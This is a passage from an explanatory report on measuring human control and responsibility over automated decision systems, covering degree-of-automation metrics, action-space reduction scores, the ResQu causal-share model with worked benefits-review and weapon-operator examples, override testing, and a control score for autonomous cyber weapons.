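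Designers can avoid the bind by keeping each person's responsibility within their authority, and their authority within what they can handle. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, connects meaningful human control with ability, authority, responsibility and accountability in a single model. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues express a similar idea in their third proposed property, that responsibility should be in proportion to ability and authority.

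A count can show how far an office falls short. Suppose managers blamed reviewers for 50 wrongful refusals last year, but according to the records, the reviewers could have reversed only 20 of them before the letters went out. The reviewers were then blamed for 30 refusals, or 60% of the total, that they had no power to change. Sterz and colleagues would say that the reviewers were not morally responsible for those 30, because they define moral responsibility as requiring the power to make a difference.

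### Automation as a loss of options

The count of refusals treats each case as either within the reviewer's power or outside it. Control engineers have tried to grade how many options a person has left. Braun, Flad and Hohmann, in *A Continuous and Quantitative Metric for the Levels of Automation*, define the degree of automation as the share of the human's options that the automation removes:

- degree of automation = 1 − (options with the automation ÷ options under manual control)

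The result is 0 under manual control and 1 under full automation. A driver can change a car's speed by any amount, so the options cannot simply be counted. For every possible change, Braun and colleagues take the least effort that the human needs to bring it about, and turn it into a weight:

- weight = e^(−effort)

A change that takes no effort has a weight of 1, and an impossible one has a weight of 0. The measure multiplies each weight by the squared distance between that change and the easiest change in its neighbourhood, then adds up the products with an integral. The total is large if the human can easily make the system do many different things.

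Suppose a driver's effort equals the desired acceleration or braking in metres per second squared, and the engine and brakes have no limits. Under manual control the total is 4, half from accelerating and half from braking. If the automation blocks all acceleration, the total falls to 2 and the degree of automation is 0.5. If the automation instead pushes back on the accelerator pedal, so that any acceleration takes one extra unit of effort, the total is about 2.74 and the degree of automation is about 0.32.

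Braun and colleagues give the example of a simulated car that approaches a stationary one from 150 metres away. With system A, the driver has full manual control until the car is 100 metres from the obstacle, when the accelerator pedal starts to push back with increasing force. At 50 metres the car begins to brake gently, although the driver can brake harder, and at 30 metres it makes an emergency stop whatever the driver does. System B pushes back twice as hard as A. System C pushes back as hard as B but starts at 130 metres. The average degree of automation over the 150 metres is 0.5577 for A, 0.5725 for B and 0.6372 for C. Doubling the force raised the average much less than starting 30 metres earlier did.

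Braun and colleagues call the metric impartial because a computer can evaluate it without human input. But someone still has to choose how to measure effort, and their example uses the size of the driver's input. In the simplified case above, doubling every effort would raise the score for the resisting pedal from 0.32 to 0.43 without any change to the car. Averaging also involves choices. A car that fully controls its speed and leaves the steering to the driver would score 0.5, because the formula weights the two equally.

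The formula also undervalues a choice between a few exact alternatives. Suppose an assistant lets the driver pick the left or right lane and then steers precisely to its middle. Each alternative is the easiest change in its own neighbourhood, so its distance is zero and it adds nothing to the total. The steering would count as fully automated, although the driver chose the lane. A reviewer's choice between approving and refusing a claim has the same structure, so the formula is a poor fit for most office decisions.

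Braun and colleagues deliberately leave out psychological factors, such as how people acquire information and reach decisions, so a sleeping driver gets the same score as an alert one. They also consider only automation that narrows the human's options, so they treat power steering, which makes some options easier, as part of the car.

Having fewer options isn't always worse. In the last 30 metres, the driver has no control over the braking and is probably safer for it. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that the usual principle of human-centred automation, that "the human must have final authority", holds only in some contexts, because people have limited capabilities. But if the automation takes that authority away, the driver should not be held responsible for how the car brakes. The Convention on Road Traffic, which requires every driver to have the vehicle under control "in all circumstances",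 shows how easily a driver can lose the authority but keep the responsibility.

### Counting the moves that another agent removes

Removing options is also something that people and robots do to each other when they share a street. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, propose a score for how far one agent's move reduces the safe moves open to another. They reason that an agent who leaves another with fewer safe moves bears some responsibility for what happens to it. For agent A's effect on agent B, the score is:

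- reduction = (B's safe moves if A makes the default move − B's safe moves given A's actual move) ÷ B's safe moves if A makes the default move

A move is safe, or "feasible", if it does not end in a collision. The default is the move that rules or customs lead others to expect from A. A score of 1 means that A has left B with no safe moves, and a negative score means that A has given B extra ones.

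In one of their examples, two agents, here called a robot and a pedestrian, stand on a single lane of squares. The robot is on the third square and the pedestrian on the fifth, and each can stay put or move up to four squares in either direction. If the robot stays put, the pedestrian has six safe moves: one square left, staying put, or one to four squares right. If the robot moves one square right, it takes the square to the pedestrian's left, and five safe moves remain. With "stay" as the default, the robot's score for that move is (6 − 5) ÷ 6, or about 0.17. The pedestrian keeps five of the six safe moves, or 83%.

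The score depends heavily on the default:

| Robot's actual move | Pedestrian's safe moves | Score if the default is to stay | Score if the default is one square right | Score if the default is two squares right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One square left | 7 | −0.17 | −0.40 | −0.75 |
| Stay | 6 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.50 |
| One square right | 5 | 0.17 | 0 | −0.25 |

Moving one square right is pushy if robots normally stand still, but considerate if they normally move two squares. George and colleagues see this dependence on the default as a strength, since stopping is normal in a supermarket aisle but not in the fast lane of a motorway. It also means that whoever sets the default largely decides who gets the blame. George and colleagues admit that it is difficult to define defaults for every situation.

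The score treats all safe moves as equally likely and equally valuable. The pedestrian loses one-sixth of the total whether the lost square led to the exit or to a wall. One good alternative can be worth more than five useless ones, so a measure of authority would have to distinguish these cases.

### Continuous motion and groups

Real robots move through continuous space rather than from square to square. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the list of moves with all the accelerations an agent could choose, each defined by a strength and a direction. The method divides this range into small cells, simulates the motion each would produce over a short period, and adds up the area of the cells whose motion causes no collision. The formula stays the same,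 with areas in place of counts.

In their main example, a robot makes a U-turn across a pedestrian's path. The pedestrian's safe area is 30% smaller than if the robot had kept its speed and direction, so the robot's score is 0.3. The pedestrian slows down, which gives the robot 10% more room, so the pedestrian's score is −0.1. In another case, an agent crossing in front of someone scores 0.1 for slowing down and −0.2 for speeding up, because speeding up gets it out of the way sooner.

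The score can miss a restriction with more than one cause. In one test case, two agents accelerate from opposite sides towards a stationary third agent. The third agent has no safe option left, but the other two each score 0. If either had not moved, the other would still have caused a collision, so neither makes a difference alone.

*Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) solves this by switching a whole group to its default moves at once. If the affected agent then has more safe moves, the group gets a positive score even if every member's individual score is 0. An agent may also have an effect only in combination with another agent that already has one. For example, one agent may block a move that becomes available only when another agent gets out of the way.

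In a simulation of a robot crossing the paths of seven pedestrians, individual scores showed the robot restricting three of them, while group scores showed it restricting all seven. The researchers also simulated three kinds of intersection traffic, with 250 cases of each. Individual scores missed the most influences when agents crossed aggressively and fewer when they were far apart. These simulations again used the grid, and the agents neither learned nor reacted to each other.

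### Applying the score to a supervisor

None of the three papers measures a supervisor's authority. They all deal with agents that share a physical space, so applying the score to a reviewer at a screen is an inference. The 2025 paper offers some support for it by allowing other definitions of a feasible action, such as one that breaks no traffic rules. For a reviewer, a feasible action could be one that takes effect before the letter goes out.

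Suppose the reviewer can normally do five things with a claim: approve it, refuse it, ask the claimant for evidence, pass it to a specialist, or hold it for a week. A new version of the software sends every letter after ten minutes, which rules out asking for evidence and holding the claim. Compared with the old version, the reduction is (5 − 3) ÷ 5, or 0.4. A supplier could report a reduction of 0 by choosing the new version as the default for comparison. The score would also be 0.4 if the reviewer had instead lost the power to approve claims and pass them on, which would be much worse for claimants. Unlike causal share, which concerns variation in the outcomes, this score does not measure what the reviewer then does.

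The group score could be the most useful part for an organisation. Suppose a reviewer cannot reverse a refusal because the software greys out the button and the payment system rejects any manual change. If only one of these were fixed, the reviewer still couldn't reverse the refusal, so an auditor who tested them one at a time could conclude that neither was an obstacle. The auditor would have to remove both together to see that they block the reviewer.

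### Why people with the power to act may not use it

Counting options leaves out whether anyone will use them. Sterz and colleagues combine the two in a definition of effective oversight. They start from the aim of reducing risk, and say that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

1. Causal power: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
2. Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
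3. Self-control: the overseer can decide on any available course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can remove this ability, as can a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
4. Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so someone who meets those three but does not want to act is responsible but ineffective. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague because different settings need different amounts of power and knowledge.

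The requirement for fitting intentions explains why a reviewer with every formal power may still let a wrongful refusal stand. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseers who must file a report whenever they override the system. Overseers who expect to have trouble justifying an override may not attempt it. Suppose the reviewer has to finish 60 claims in a 7.5-hour day, or one every 7.5 minutes, and each override requires a 20-minute report. Two overrides would use up the time for more than five claims. A reviewer who overrides the system often will therefore miss the target, even though overrides are allowed.

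Conflicting roles can have the same effect. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. If the only remedy is to invite people the software ranked lower, the manager has a reason not to look for unfairness. A duty to explain decisions may make overseers more attentive, or it may make them afraid to depart from the software's recommendations.

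Willingness also depends on how the job is designed. In the workshops on overseeing an AI grader, Faas and colleagues found that the experts wanted an interface that gave them a clear account of their role and responsibilities, contact with other overseers, and a chance to contribute something meaningful. The workshops did not test whether meeting those wishes makes overseers more likely to override a wrong mark.

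### Testing authority

Sterz and colleagues offer concepts and not tests, but their examples suggest what to test. An organisation could plant wrongful refusals among a reviewer's ordinary claims and record how far each one gets towards a correction. The figures here are invented:

| Stage | Claims | Share of the previous stage | What a low share may indicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester plants a wrongful refusal | 50 | – | – |
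| The reviewer notices it | 40 | 80% | Too little evidence, time or skill |
| The reviewer tries to override it | 24 | 60% | Fear of penalties, unsuitable alternatives or lack of interest |
| The override takes effect in time | 18 | 75% | Broken, slow or ignored controls |

Only 18 of the 50 wrongful refusals, or 36%, end in a correction. Better training would help with the 10 that the reviewer missed, but not with the 16 that the reviewer noticed and let pass or the 6 for which the override failed. The tester can find out what reviewers noticed by asking them to record their judgement of each claim confidentially before they decide. As with situation-awareness probes, the tester should leave the question out for some reviewers, in case asking it changes what reviewers do.

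The last stage requires a record of failed overrides as well as successful ones. Many systems log an override only after it has gone through, so every recorded override would look effective. The tester should also check again a few weeks later, in case a manager or an automatic update has restored the refusal.

Stop controls need testing under the conditions in which people would use them, such as during a night shift, on a slow network or while the agent is busy. The tester should use an ordinary reviewer's account, because an engineer's account may have permissions that the reviewer lacks. Even if a control works in 30 out of 30 trials, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 11%.

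Penalties for overriding the software are harder to measure. An organisation can compare the appraisals, bonuses, shifts and contract renewals of staff who often override it with those of staff who rarely do. A gap would not prove that managers punish overrides, since people who override often may have harder cases or worse judgement. The result would be more convincing if the comparison included only staff who handled similar claims and counted only overrides that a later audit found to be right. The extra minutes each override takes are easier to record and may deter more people than open punishment does.

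### What an override rate can show

Organisations often already have an override rate, the share of the system's outputs that people reject or change. A low rate does not show that reviewers lack authority. Suppose reviewers in each of two offices override ten of 1,000 recommendations. In the first office, the software made ten mistakes and the reviewers corrected them all. In the second, it made 100 mistakes and the reviewers corrected ten. Both offices have an override rate of 1%, but the second let 90 mistakes through.

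The reviewers in the second office may have had the authority to reject the other 90 recommendations but failed to see that they were wrong. Or they may have seen the mistakes but expected trouble if they objected, or tried to object and found that the button did nothing. The planted refusals can distinguish these explanations because the tester knows which recommendations were wrong and what the reviewer tried to do.

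A high override rate doesn't prove that the human has authority either. Some overrides may never have taken effect. Others may have been unnecessary, since Sterz and colleagues note that people in badly designed jobs sometimes override a system on purpose to feel needed.

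## Measuring the human share in the outcome

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, to calculate how far the final decisions depend on the person rather than on the machine, which an override rate does not show. They credit the human with the share of the variation in outcomes that the system's own output does not account for, and express this causal share as a number between 0 and 1.

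Douer and Meyer distinguish role responsibility, the duties that come with a job, from causal responsibility, the effect a person's actions have on the outcome. A person can have role responsibility but little causal responsibility. This can happen because of the double bind, in which people must answer for outcomes they lack the authority to change. It can also happen when a person has full authority but works with a machine so accurate that they rarely have a reason to use that authority.

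To see how the measure works, suppose someone tries to guess the reviewer's decisions last month from the benefits software's recommendations. If the reviewer always followed the software, every guess is right and the reviewer's share is 0. If the recommendations don't help at all, the share is 1.

### Entropy and the formula

The model measures how hard the guessing is with entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon defined in 1948. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If the reviewer refuses half of all claims, each decision has an entropy of one bit. If the reviewer refuses 1% of claims, anyone who guesses "approved" will nearly always be right, and the entropy is only 0.08 bits. For a choice between two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, the formula is:

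- H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Let X be the reviewer's decision and Y the software's recommendation. H(X) is the uncertainty about the decision for someone who has not seen the recommendation. H(X|Y), the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty that remains once that person has seen it. It equals the uncertainty about the pair, H(X,Y), minus the uncertainty about the recommendation alone, H(Y). The causal share is the fraction of the original uncertainty that remains:

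- causal share = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] ÷ H(X)

In this simplest case, the machine gives a two-way classification and the human makes the final decision. The general formula compares the final action with everything the machine observed, inferred and selected, using the four stages of work that Parasuraman and colleagues described.

### A worked example

Suppose the software recommends refusing half of the claims and approving the rest, and the reviewer overrides 5% of each kind of recommendation. Of 1,000 claims, the reviewer then refuses 475 that the software recommended refusing and 25 that it recommended approving. The reviewer refuses 500 in total, so H(X) is one bit. Once the recommendation is known, the reviewer has a 95% chance of following it, so the remaining entropy is 0.29 bits. The causal share is 0.29 ÷ 1, or 0.29.

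Other rates of agreement give these shares:

| Reviewer agrees with the software | Causal share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 0% | 0 |

The share rises steeply at first as the reviewer changes more decisions, because even a few unpredictable departures add a lot of uncertainty. It is therefore not the same as the fraction of decisions changed. A reviewer who always does the opposite of what the software recommends gets a share of 0, because that reviewer is as predictable as one who always obeys.

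The same rate of agreement can also produce different shares. If the software recommends refusing only 10% of claims and the reviewer still rejects 5% of recommendations of each kind, the reviewer refuses 14% of claims. H(X) falls to 0.58 bits, and the share rises from 0.29 to 0.49. The formula printed in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* subtracts H(X) where it should subtract H(Y), so using it as printed would give a share of 0.29 in this case.

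Leaving out part of the machine's output can inflate the share. Suppose the software also displays a confidence score for each recommendation, and the reviewer rejects a recommendation whenever the score is below 60%, which happens for 5% of claims. An auditor who recorded only the recommendations would calculate a share of 0.29. If the auditor also recorded the scores, the reviewer's decisions would be predictable from the machine's output and the share would be 0.

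Small samples also make the estimate unreliable. If a reviewer agrees with the software on all 50 claims in a sample, the estimated share is 0, but the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be as high as 7%, which would give a share of 0.37 in the balanced example.

### The share of a weapon operator

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that finds objects, classifies each one as a target or not, and involves an operator before or during the attack. The operator and the machine observe different properties of each object, such as its appearance and the signals it emits. Each has a detection sensitivity, d′, which measures how well they can tell targets from other objects. A rational operator combines both sources of information by requiring less evidence before attacking when the machine has classified the object as a target, and more when it has not.

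In the main calculation, 20% of the objects are targets, and getting a non-target right is worth two-thirds as much as getting a target right. That would be a questionable valuation near civilians, but Douer and Meyer found that other values led to the same conclusions as long as the operator and the machine shared them:

| Machine's d′ compared with the operator's | Operator's causal share |
|---|---|
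| Less than a third | Close to 100% |
| Equal, with both low | 60–80% |
| Equal, with both high | 40–60% |
| More than twice | Below 20% |
| More than three times | Close to 0% |

An operator who can stop any attack may have a share of the outcome below 20%, because a sensible person would nearly always follow a much better classifier. The share falls as the machine improves, even if the operator's skill and authority stay the same.

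The operator's share depends heavily on how closely the machine's values match the operator's. When the machine's d′ was three times the operator's and both required a similar amount of evidence before attacking, the operator's share was below 10%. When their thresholds differed by a factor of more than ten, it rose to 40–50%. A machine that classifies almost everything as a target gives a cautious operator very little information, so the operator has to rely on other evidence.

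### In the loop and on the loop

The model can give the same share to an operator in the loop and one on the loop. In both designs, the operator decides whether to attack, using the same information. The designs differ in whether the operator must act to carry out that decision, and the formula does not include this.

It also leaves out time. An operator who needs ten seconds to decide may be adequate as a gate, because the weapon waits for the decision, but useless as a switch if the weapon fires after five seconds. The two designs give the operator equal shares only if the operator always decides in time.

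Even without a deadline, people may behave differently when supervising automation than when receiving its advice. In *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, Saad and Meyer (2025) gave 400 participants a detection task with help from automation. Participants tended to contribute less to the outcome when they supervised the automation's decisions than when it only advised them. With real people, the same information can thus lead to different human shares in the outcome.

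A person who acts as a gate, whose approval is required, can also have a share of 0. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* describes an operator who sits alone in a room and presses a button to authorise an attack each time a light goes on. The weapon cannot fire without the operator, but anyone who knows when the light goes on can predict every press. The hurried benefits reviewer, who sees only a recommendation, is in much the same position.

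The formula is undefined for an operator who refuses every attack, even though this operator has stopped every attack the machine would have made. There is no uncertainty about the decision, whether or not the machine's classification is known, so the formula divides zero by zero.

### What the model assumes

The formula needs only a record of what the machine and the human did, or a reliable estimate of how often each combination occurs. Predicting the share of a weapon operator in advance takes several more assumptions:

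- The evidence from targets and from other objects follows two bell curves with the same spread.
- The machine's errors are unrelated to the operator's, because the two look at different properties. An operator who studies the same blurred image as the machine would add less.
- The operator knows how sensitive the machine is and where its threshold lies.
- The operator is rational and makes the best possible use of both sources.
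- The operator's view of what each mistake costs does not depend on the machine's classification. Someone who fears punishment for overruling the machine would break this assumption.

Douer and Meyer call this a best case. They also leave out stress, workload and training.

Both the prediction and the measurement assume stable conditions. A one-month average could hide the fact that a reviewer checked carefully for two weeks and then approved everything. Douer and Meyer suggest calculating the share repeatedly to see whether it settles. *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) presents a separate model for changing conditions.

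### Two laboratory experiments

Real people are not perfectly rational, so Douer and Meyer compared the model's predictions with what students at Tel Aviv University did. The students played quality inspectors in a factory. Each product appeared as a rectangle. Defective products tended to be longer, but their lengths overlapped with those of good products. A red or green square showed how an automated system had classified the product. Students gained one point for each right answer, lost one point for rejecting a good product, and lost two points for accepting a defective one. They judged 100 products with each of two systems, the first 50 for practice.

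The first experiment had 60 participants. The researchers set each participant's d′ at either 1 or 2.3 by changing how much the lengths overlapped. Everyone worked with both a weak system (d′ of 1) and an accurate one (d′ of 2.3), which used the threshold that would also have been best for the participants.

The second experiment had 30 participants, all with a d′ of 1, and two systems, both with a d′ of 2.3. One system used the same threshold as before. The other had a much lower threshold for raising an alarm and flagged 99.6% of the defective products but also 65% of the good ones.

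After working with each system, participants rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the averages:

| Experiment | Participants' d′ | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 1 | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2.3 | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 1 | 2.3 | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 2 | 1 | Accurate, same threshold | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
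| 2 | 1 | Accurate, different threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The last row confirms the model's least obvious prediction, that participants would rely much less on a system with the wrong threshold even though it was just as sensitive as the other system. It showed red for about 80% of products, and only about half of those were defective, so participants had to use their own judgement for most products.

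Across the six conditions, the correlation between the predicted and measured shares was 0.98. A correlation this high means that the points lie close to a straight line, but the predictions can still be wrong. On the best-fitting line, a prediction of 12% corresponds to a measured share of about 44%, and a prediction of 87% corresponds to about 88%. The model ranked the conditions well, but its predictions were far off when weak classifiers used an accurate system.

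With a d′ of 1 and the accurate system, a perfectly rational participant would have overruled the system on about 1.6% of products. A share of 46% corresponds to overruling it on roughly 10%. Douer and Meyer's analysis suggests that these participants overestimated their own ability compared with the system's.

Their larger share made the results worse. Together with the system, they reached a d′ of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone. With a neutral threshold, those values correspond to about 84% and 87% of products classified correctly. These participants would have done better to copy the coloured square, which would have made their share 0. A high causal share can therefore be a sign that someone is interfering too much.

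The task was simple, feedback came immediately, and most participants were engineering students. A benefits reviewer may never learn which refusals were wrong and so has much less chance to find out how good the software is.

### How responsible people feel and how others judge them

Participants had a fairly good sense of their own contribution. Their average ratings correlated at 0.943 with the measured shares, again across only six conditions. But the ratings seem to have depended mainly on how good participants thought the system was, and less on how much they had contributed. A supplier who persuaded users that its software was excellent might therefore make them feel less responsible without changing their behaviour.

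People who use an automated system and people who watch them may judge the user's responsibility differently. Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One’s Own or Another Person’s Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, paired participants so that one used an automated system while the other only observed. The users tended to blame bad outcomes on the system more than on their own limitations. The observers gave too little weight to the system's capabilities when they judged how responsible the user was. Douer and Meyer warn that managers could make the same mistake as the observers and blame employees who were right to trust the system.

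Observers do take some account of the machine's role. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* reports a study in which 300 people read about a fictional human reviewer of legal decisions. They held the reviewer more responsible when the AI only supplied information than when it had a larger role. The descriptions also varied the reviewer's authority and how easily the reviewer could intervene, so the study can't establish which of the three mattered.

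### Judging a single decision

Investigators usually want to know about one decision, so an average human share is of little use to them. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS reported losing more than $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had not acted on an earlier warning from its monitoring systems, and its chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether that was fair, since many warning systems produce so many false alarms that ignoring a warning may be reasonable.

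Entropy describes how often things happen, so it can't be calculated from a single event. For single events in which the human made the final choice, Douer and Meyer propose two other measures. The first is how much the human's own information contributed to the conclusion that the evidence supported, and the second is how reasonable the choice was.

Suppose a reviewer must decide on a claim that was equally likely to be valid or invalid before anyone looked at it. The reviewer's own evidence alone would put the chance that it is invalid at 25%, and the software's output alone would put it at 90%. If the two sources are independent, together they make it 75%. The measure compares this conclusion with what each source would have supported by itself:

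- human share in the information = distance from the software-only view ÷ (distance from the software-only view + distance from the human-only view)

Douer and Meyer use the Jensen-Shannon distance, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. Here the combined conclusion is much closer to the software-only view (a distance of 0.17) than to the human-only view (0.43), so the human share is about 0.28. If both sources had supported the same conclusion, the share would have been 0.5.

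For the second measure, suppose that a wrongful refusal costs 2 units and a wrongful approval costs 1. With a 75% chance that the claim is invalid, refusing it has an expected cost of 0.5 and approving it 0.75. The formula compares the reviewer's choice with the best one available:

- reasonableness = e^(expected cost of the best choice − expected cost of the actual choice)

Refusing the claim scores 1, even if the claim later turns out to be valid, because the score depends only on what the reviewer could have known. Approving it scores e^(−0.25), or 0.78. But if the investigator had written the same costs in a smaller unit, as 20 and 10, approving it would score only 0.08. Because the score depends on the unit, an investigator could make the same decision look sensible or reckless. For the score to be fair, investigators would have to fix the unit before they looked at the case.

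The calculation also starts from what a rational person would have concluded, because a reviewer's actual beliefs are not recorded and an investigator who tries to reconstruct them already knows how the case ended.

### Whether the share measures control

A reviewer who ignores the claims and decides by tossing a coin gets a causal share of 1. Knowing the software's recommendation does not help predict the toss, so the formula attributes all of the uncertainty to the human. Claimants would hardly say that this reviewer meaningfully controls the process. The decisions fail the tracking condition because they do not respond to any reason for or against a claim.

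The formula also treats good and bad overrides alike, because it does not include whether a decision is correct. Suppose the software recommends refusing 500 of 1,000 claims and makes 50 errors, half of them wrongful refusals and half wrongful approvals. One reviewer overrides exactly the 50 wrong recommendations. Another overrides 50 recommendations at random, half of them refusals. Both have a share of 0.29, but the first leaves no errors, while the second can expect to correct two or three and introduce about 47, leaving about 95.

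The opposite problem is that a vigilant supervisor of an accurate machine gets a low share. Suppose a better version of the software makes only 5 errors in 10,000 claims, and the supervisor catches all of them. The supervisor's share is about 0.006, compared with 0.29 for the reviewer of the old version, although both caught every error. In a month without errors, the share would be exactly 0, the same as for a supervisor who checked nothing. The formula leaves out the counterfactual that Baum and Laux stress, that a vigilant supervisor would have stopped a faulty output.

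Douer and Meyer assume only that nobody has meaningful control over a system without bearing "some causal responsibility" for its results. This premise is narrower than the claim that a larger share means better control. It makes a share above 0 a necessary condition for meaningful control. The coin-tosser does not refute it, since someone can meet that condition and still lack control.

The vigilant supervisor is a harder case. The model averages over every situation that could arise, including rare faults, so this supervisor's true share is slightly above 0 and the premise still holds. In practice, a share that small may be impossible to detect. At an error rate of 5 in 10,000 outputs, a sample of 1,000 has a 61% chance of containing no errors. An auditor who finds a share of 0 cannot tell whether the supervisor would have let a fault pass or had no fault to stop.

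The 2018 paper goes beyond this premise by treating the human share as the level of meaningful involvement and calling human-in-the-loop policies misleading. The example of the operator who obeys a light shows that such a policy can fail, but a low share alone does not show this, because good supervision of good software also produces a low share.

### What a counterfactual measure would add

A counterfactual measure would record what would have happened if something had been different. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern devised one for groups of agents. It gives an agent a responsibility of 1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make the agent's action decisive. If three reviewers vote two to one to refuse a claim, each of the two who voted to refuse is decisive and gets 1. If they vote three to zero, one other vote would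 have to change before any one reviewer's vote was decisive, so each gets ½.

Douer and Meyer rejected this measure for designing systems because it covers one known set of actions and leaves out probability. It also would not distinguish the vigilant supervisor from a sleeping one. With a working stop button, either could have changed any output that passed, so both would get 1, regardless of whether they would have intervened.

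To find that out, the tester has to change the machine's output instead of the human's action. The tester could take claims with known answers and give some reviewers the right recommendation and others, chosen at random, the wrong one. If 24 of 30 reviewers reject a wrong recommendation and 3 of 30 reject the right one for the same claim, the difference is 80% − 10%, or 70 percentage points. This uses the same two rates as d′, and it separates the people whom the causal share confuses:

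| Person | Causal share | Rejects faulty outputs | Rejects sound outputs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Overrides all errors of software that is 95% accurate | 0.29 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Overrides 5% of outputs at random | 0.29 | 5% | 5% | 0 points |
| Overrides all errors of software that is 99.95% accurate | 0.006 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
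| Sleeps while the software runs | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

Unlike the causal share, the test requires an agreed right answer for every claim. Its result covers only the kinds of fault that the tester planted, and it doesn't measure how often the supervisor changed real decisions. The supervisor of the 99.95% accurate software scores 100 points but changed only 5 decisions in 10,000, so anyone who wants to know who shaped last year's decisions still needs the causal share.

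Using either measure to assign blame also requires judging what the person could have known. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) faults earlier frameworks for leaving out what each agent could be expected to know. If the reviewer's screen never showed the evidence that would have exposed a wrongful refusal, the test would correctly record a missed fault, even though the reviewer could not have found it.

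## Combining the measures into one score

One supervisor can have a Brier score, a d′, a probability of intervening in time and a causal share, all in different units. A regulator who has to approve or reject a system may want a single number. A composite score puts several measures on a common scale and combines them with a formula.

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, propose such a score for state cyber weapons that choose their own targets and actions without a human approving each attack. They use public reports to rate how well the state controls the weapon on five components:

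| Component | Weight | Score of 0 | Score of 0.5 | Score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.25 | No documented analysis of the weapon's behaviour before use | Known capabilities, but no analysis of emergent behaviour | Documented behaviour for all conditions of use |
| Prediction | 0.25 | The state cannot tell how the weapon selects targets | – | The state can list the possible targets in advance |
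| Override | 0.30 | No way to abort | Aborting needs a channel that may be unavailable | A designated operator can abort at any time |
| Time | 0.10 | An action is irreversible as soon as the state can observe it | – | The state has hours or more to intervene |
| Audit | 0.10 | No log of individual actions survives | – | Logs survive, and an outside body can review them |

Raters can also give scores in between. The total is a weighted average:

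- control score = 0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that kept access to parts of American infrastructure for at least five years, scores 0.70 for understanding, 0.65 for prediction, 0.61 for override, and 0.70 each for time and audit. Its total is 0.175 + 0.1625 + 0.183 + 0.07 + 0.07, or about 0.66. This is the highest of the eleven documented operations, and the lowest is 0.19.

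Nayak and colleagues give override the largest weight because the EU's AI Act and Red Cross guidance both emphasise the ability to stop a system. They found no study in which experts had put numerical weights on these components, and they call their own weights and scores "illustrative".

Some of the scores are hard to reconcile with the scale. Nayak and colleagues say that NotPetya, malware that spread through Ukrainian tax software and caused about $10 billion of damage, had no built-in way to abort, yet they give it 0.29 for override. A weapon with no way to abort should get 0. They also use the lower score whenever public reports do not cover a component. This makes their finding that no documented operation was under adequate control more likely, although they think it works against that finding.

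### A threshold that depends on the target

The score a weapon needs rises with the probability that its target is civilian. Nayak and colleagues start from two rules of humanitarian law. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilian targets from military ones, and proportionality forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage. They imagine a system that only just satisfies both rules and use its total as the threshold:

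- required score for understanding, prediction, time and audit = π
- required score for override = 1 − 1/R
- threshold = 0.70 × π + 0.30 × (1 − 1/R)

Here π is the highest probability of being civilian among the possible targets, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. In the main setting, π is 0.85 and R is 15. The required override score is then about 0.93, and the threshold is 0.595 + 0.28, or 0.875.

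All eleven documented operations fall well short of this. Nayak and colleagues also score a hypothetical AI system that defends a state's networks. It has been through a public legal review, may not disrupt anything outside those networks, logs its actions for legislators to review, and has a kill switch. It scores 0.91, which is enough for any π up to 0.90. If the target is certainly civilian, the threshold is 0.98, which the system does not meet.

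The threshold rests on assumptions that Nayak and colleagues do not test. They do not explain why an 85% probability that a target is civilian should equal a score of 0.85 for keeping logs, which is a different kind of quantity. They acknowledge that no court has adopted a ratio of 15. A system with perfect scores would also clear the threshold for a target that is certainly civilian, although humanitarian law forbids attacking such a target however good the control is.

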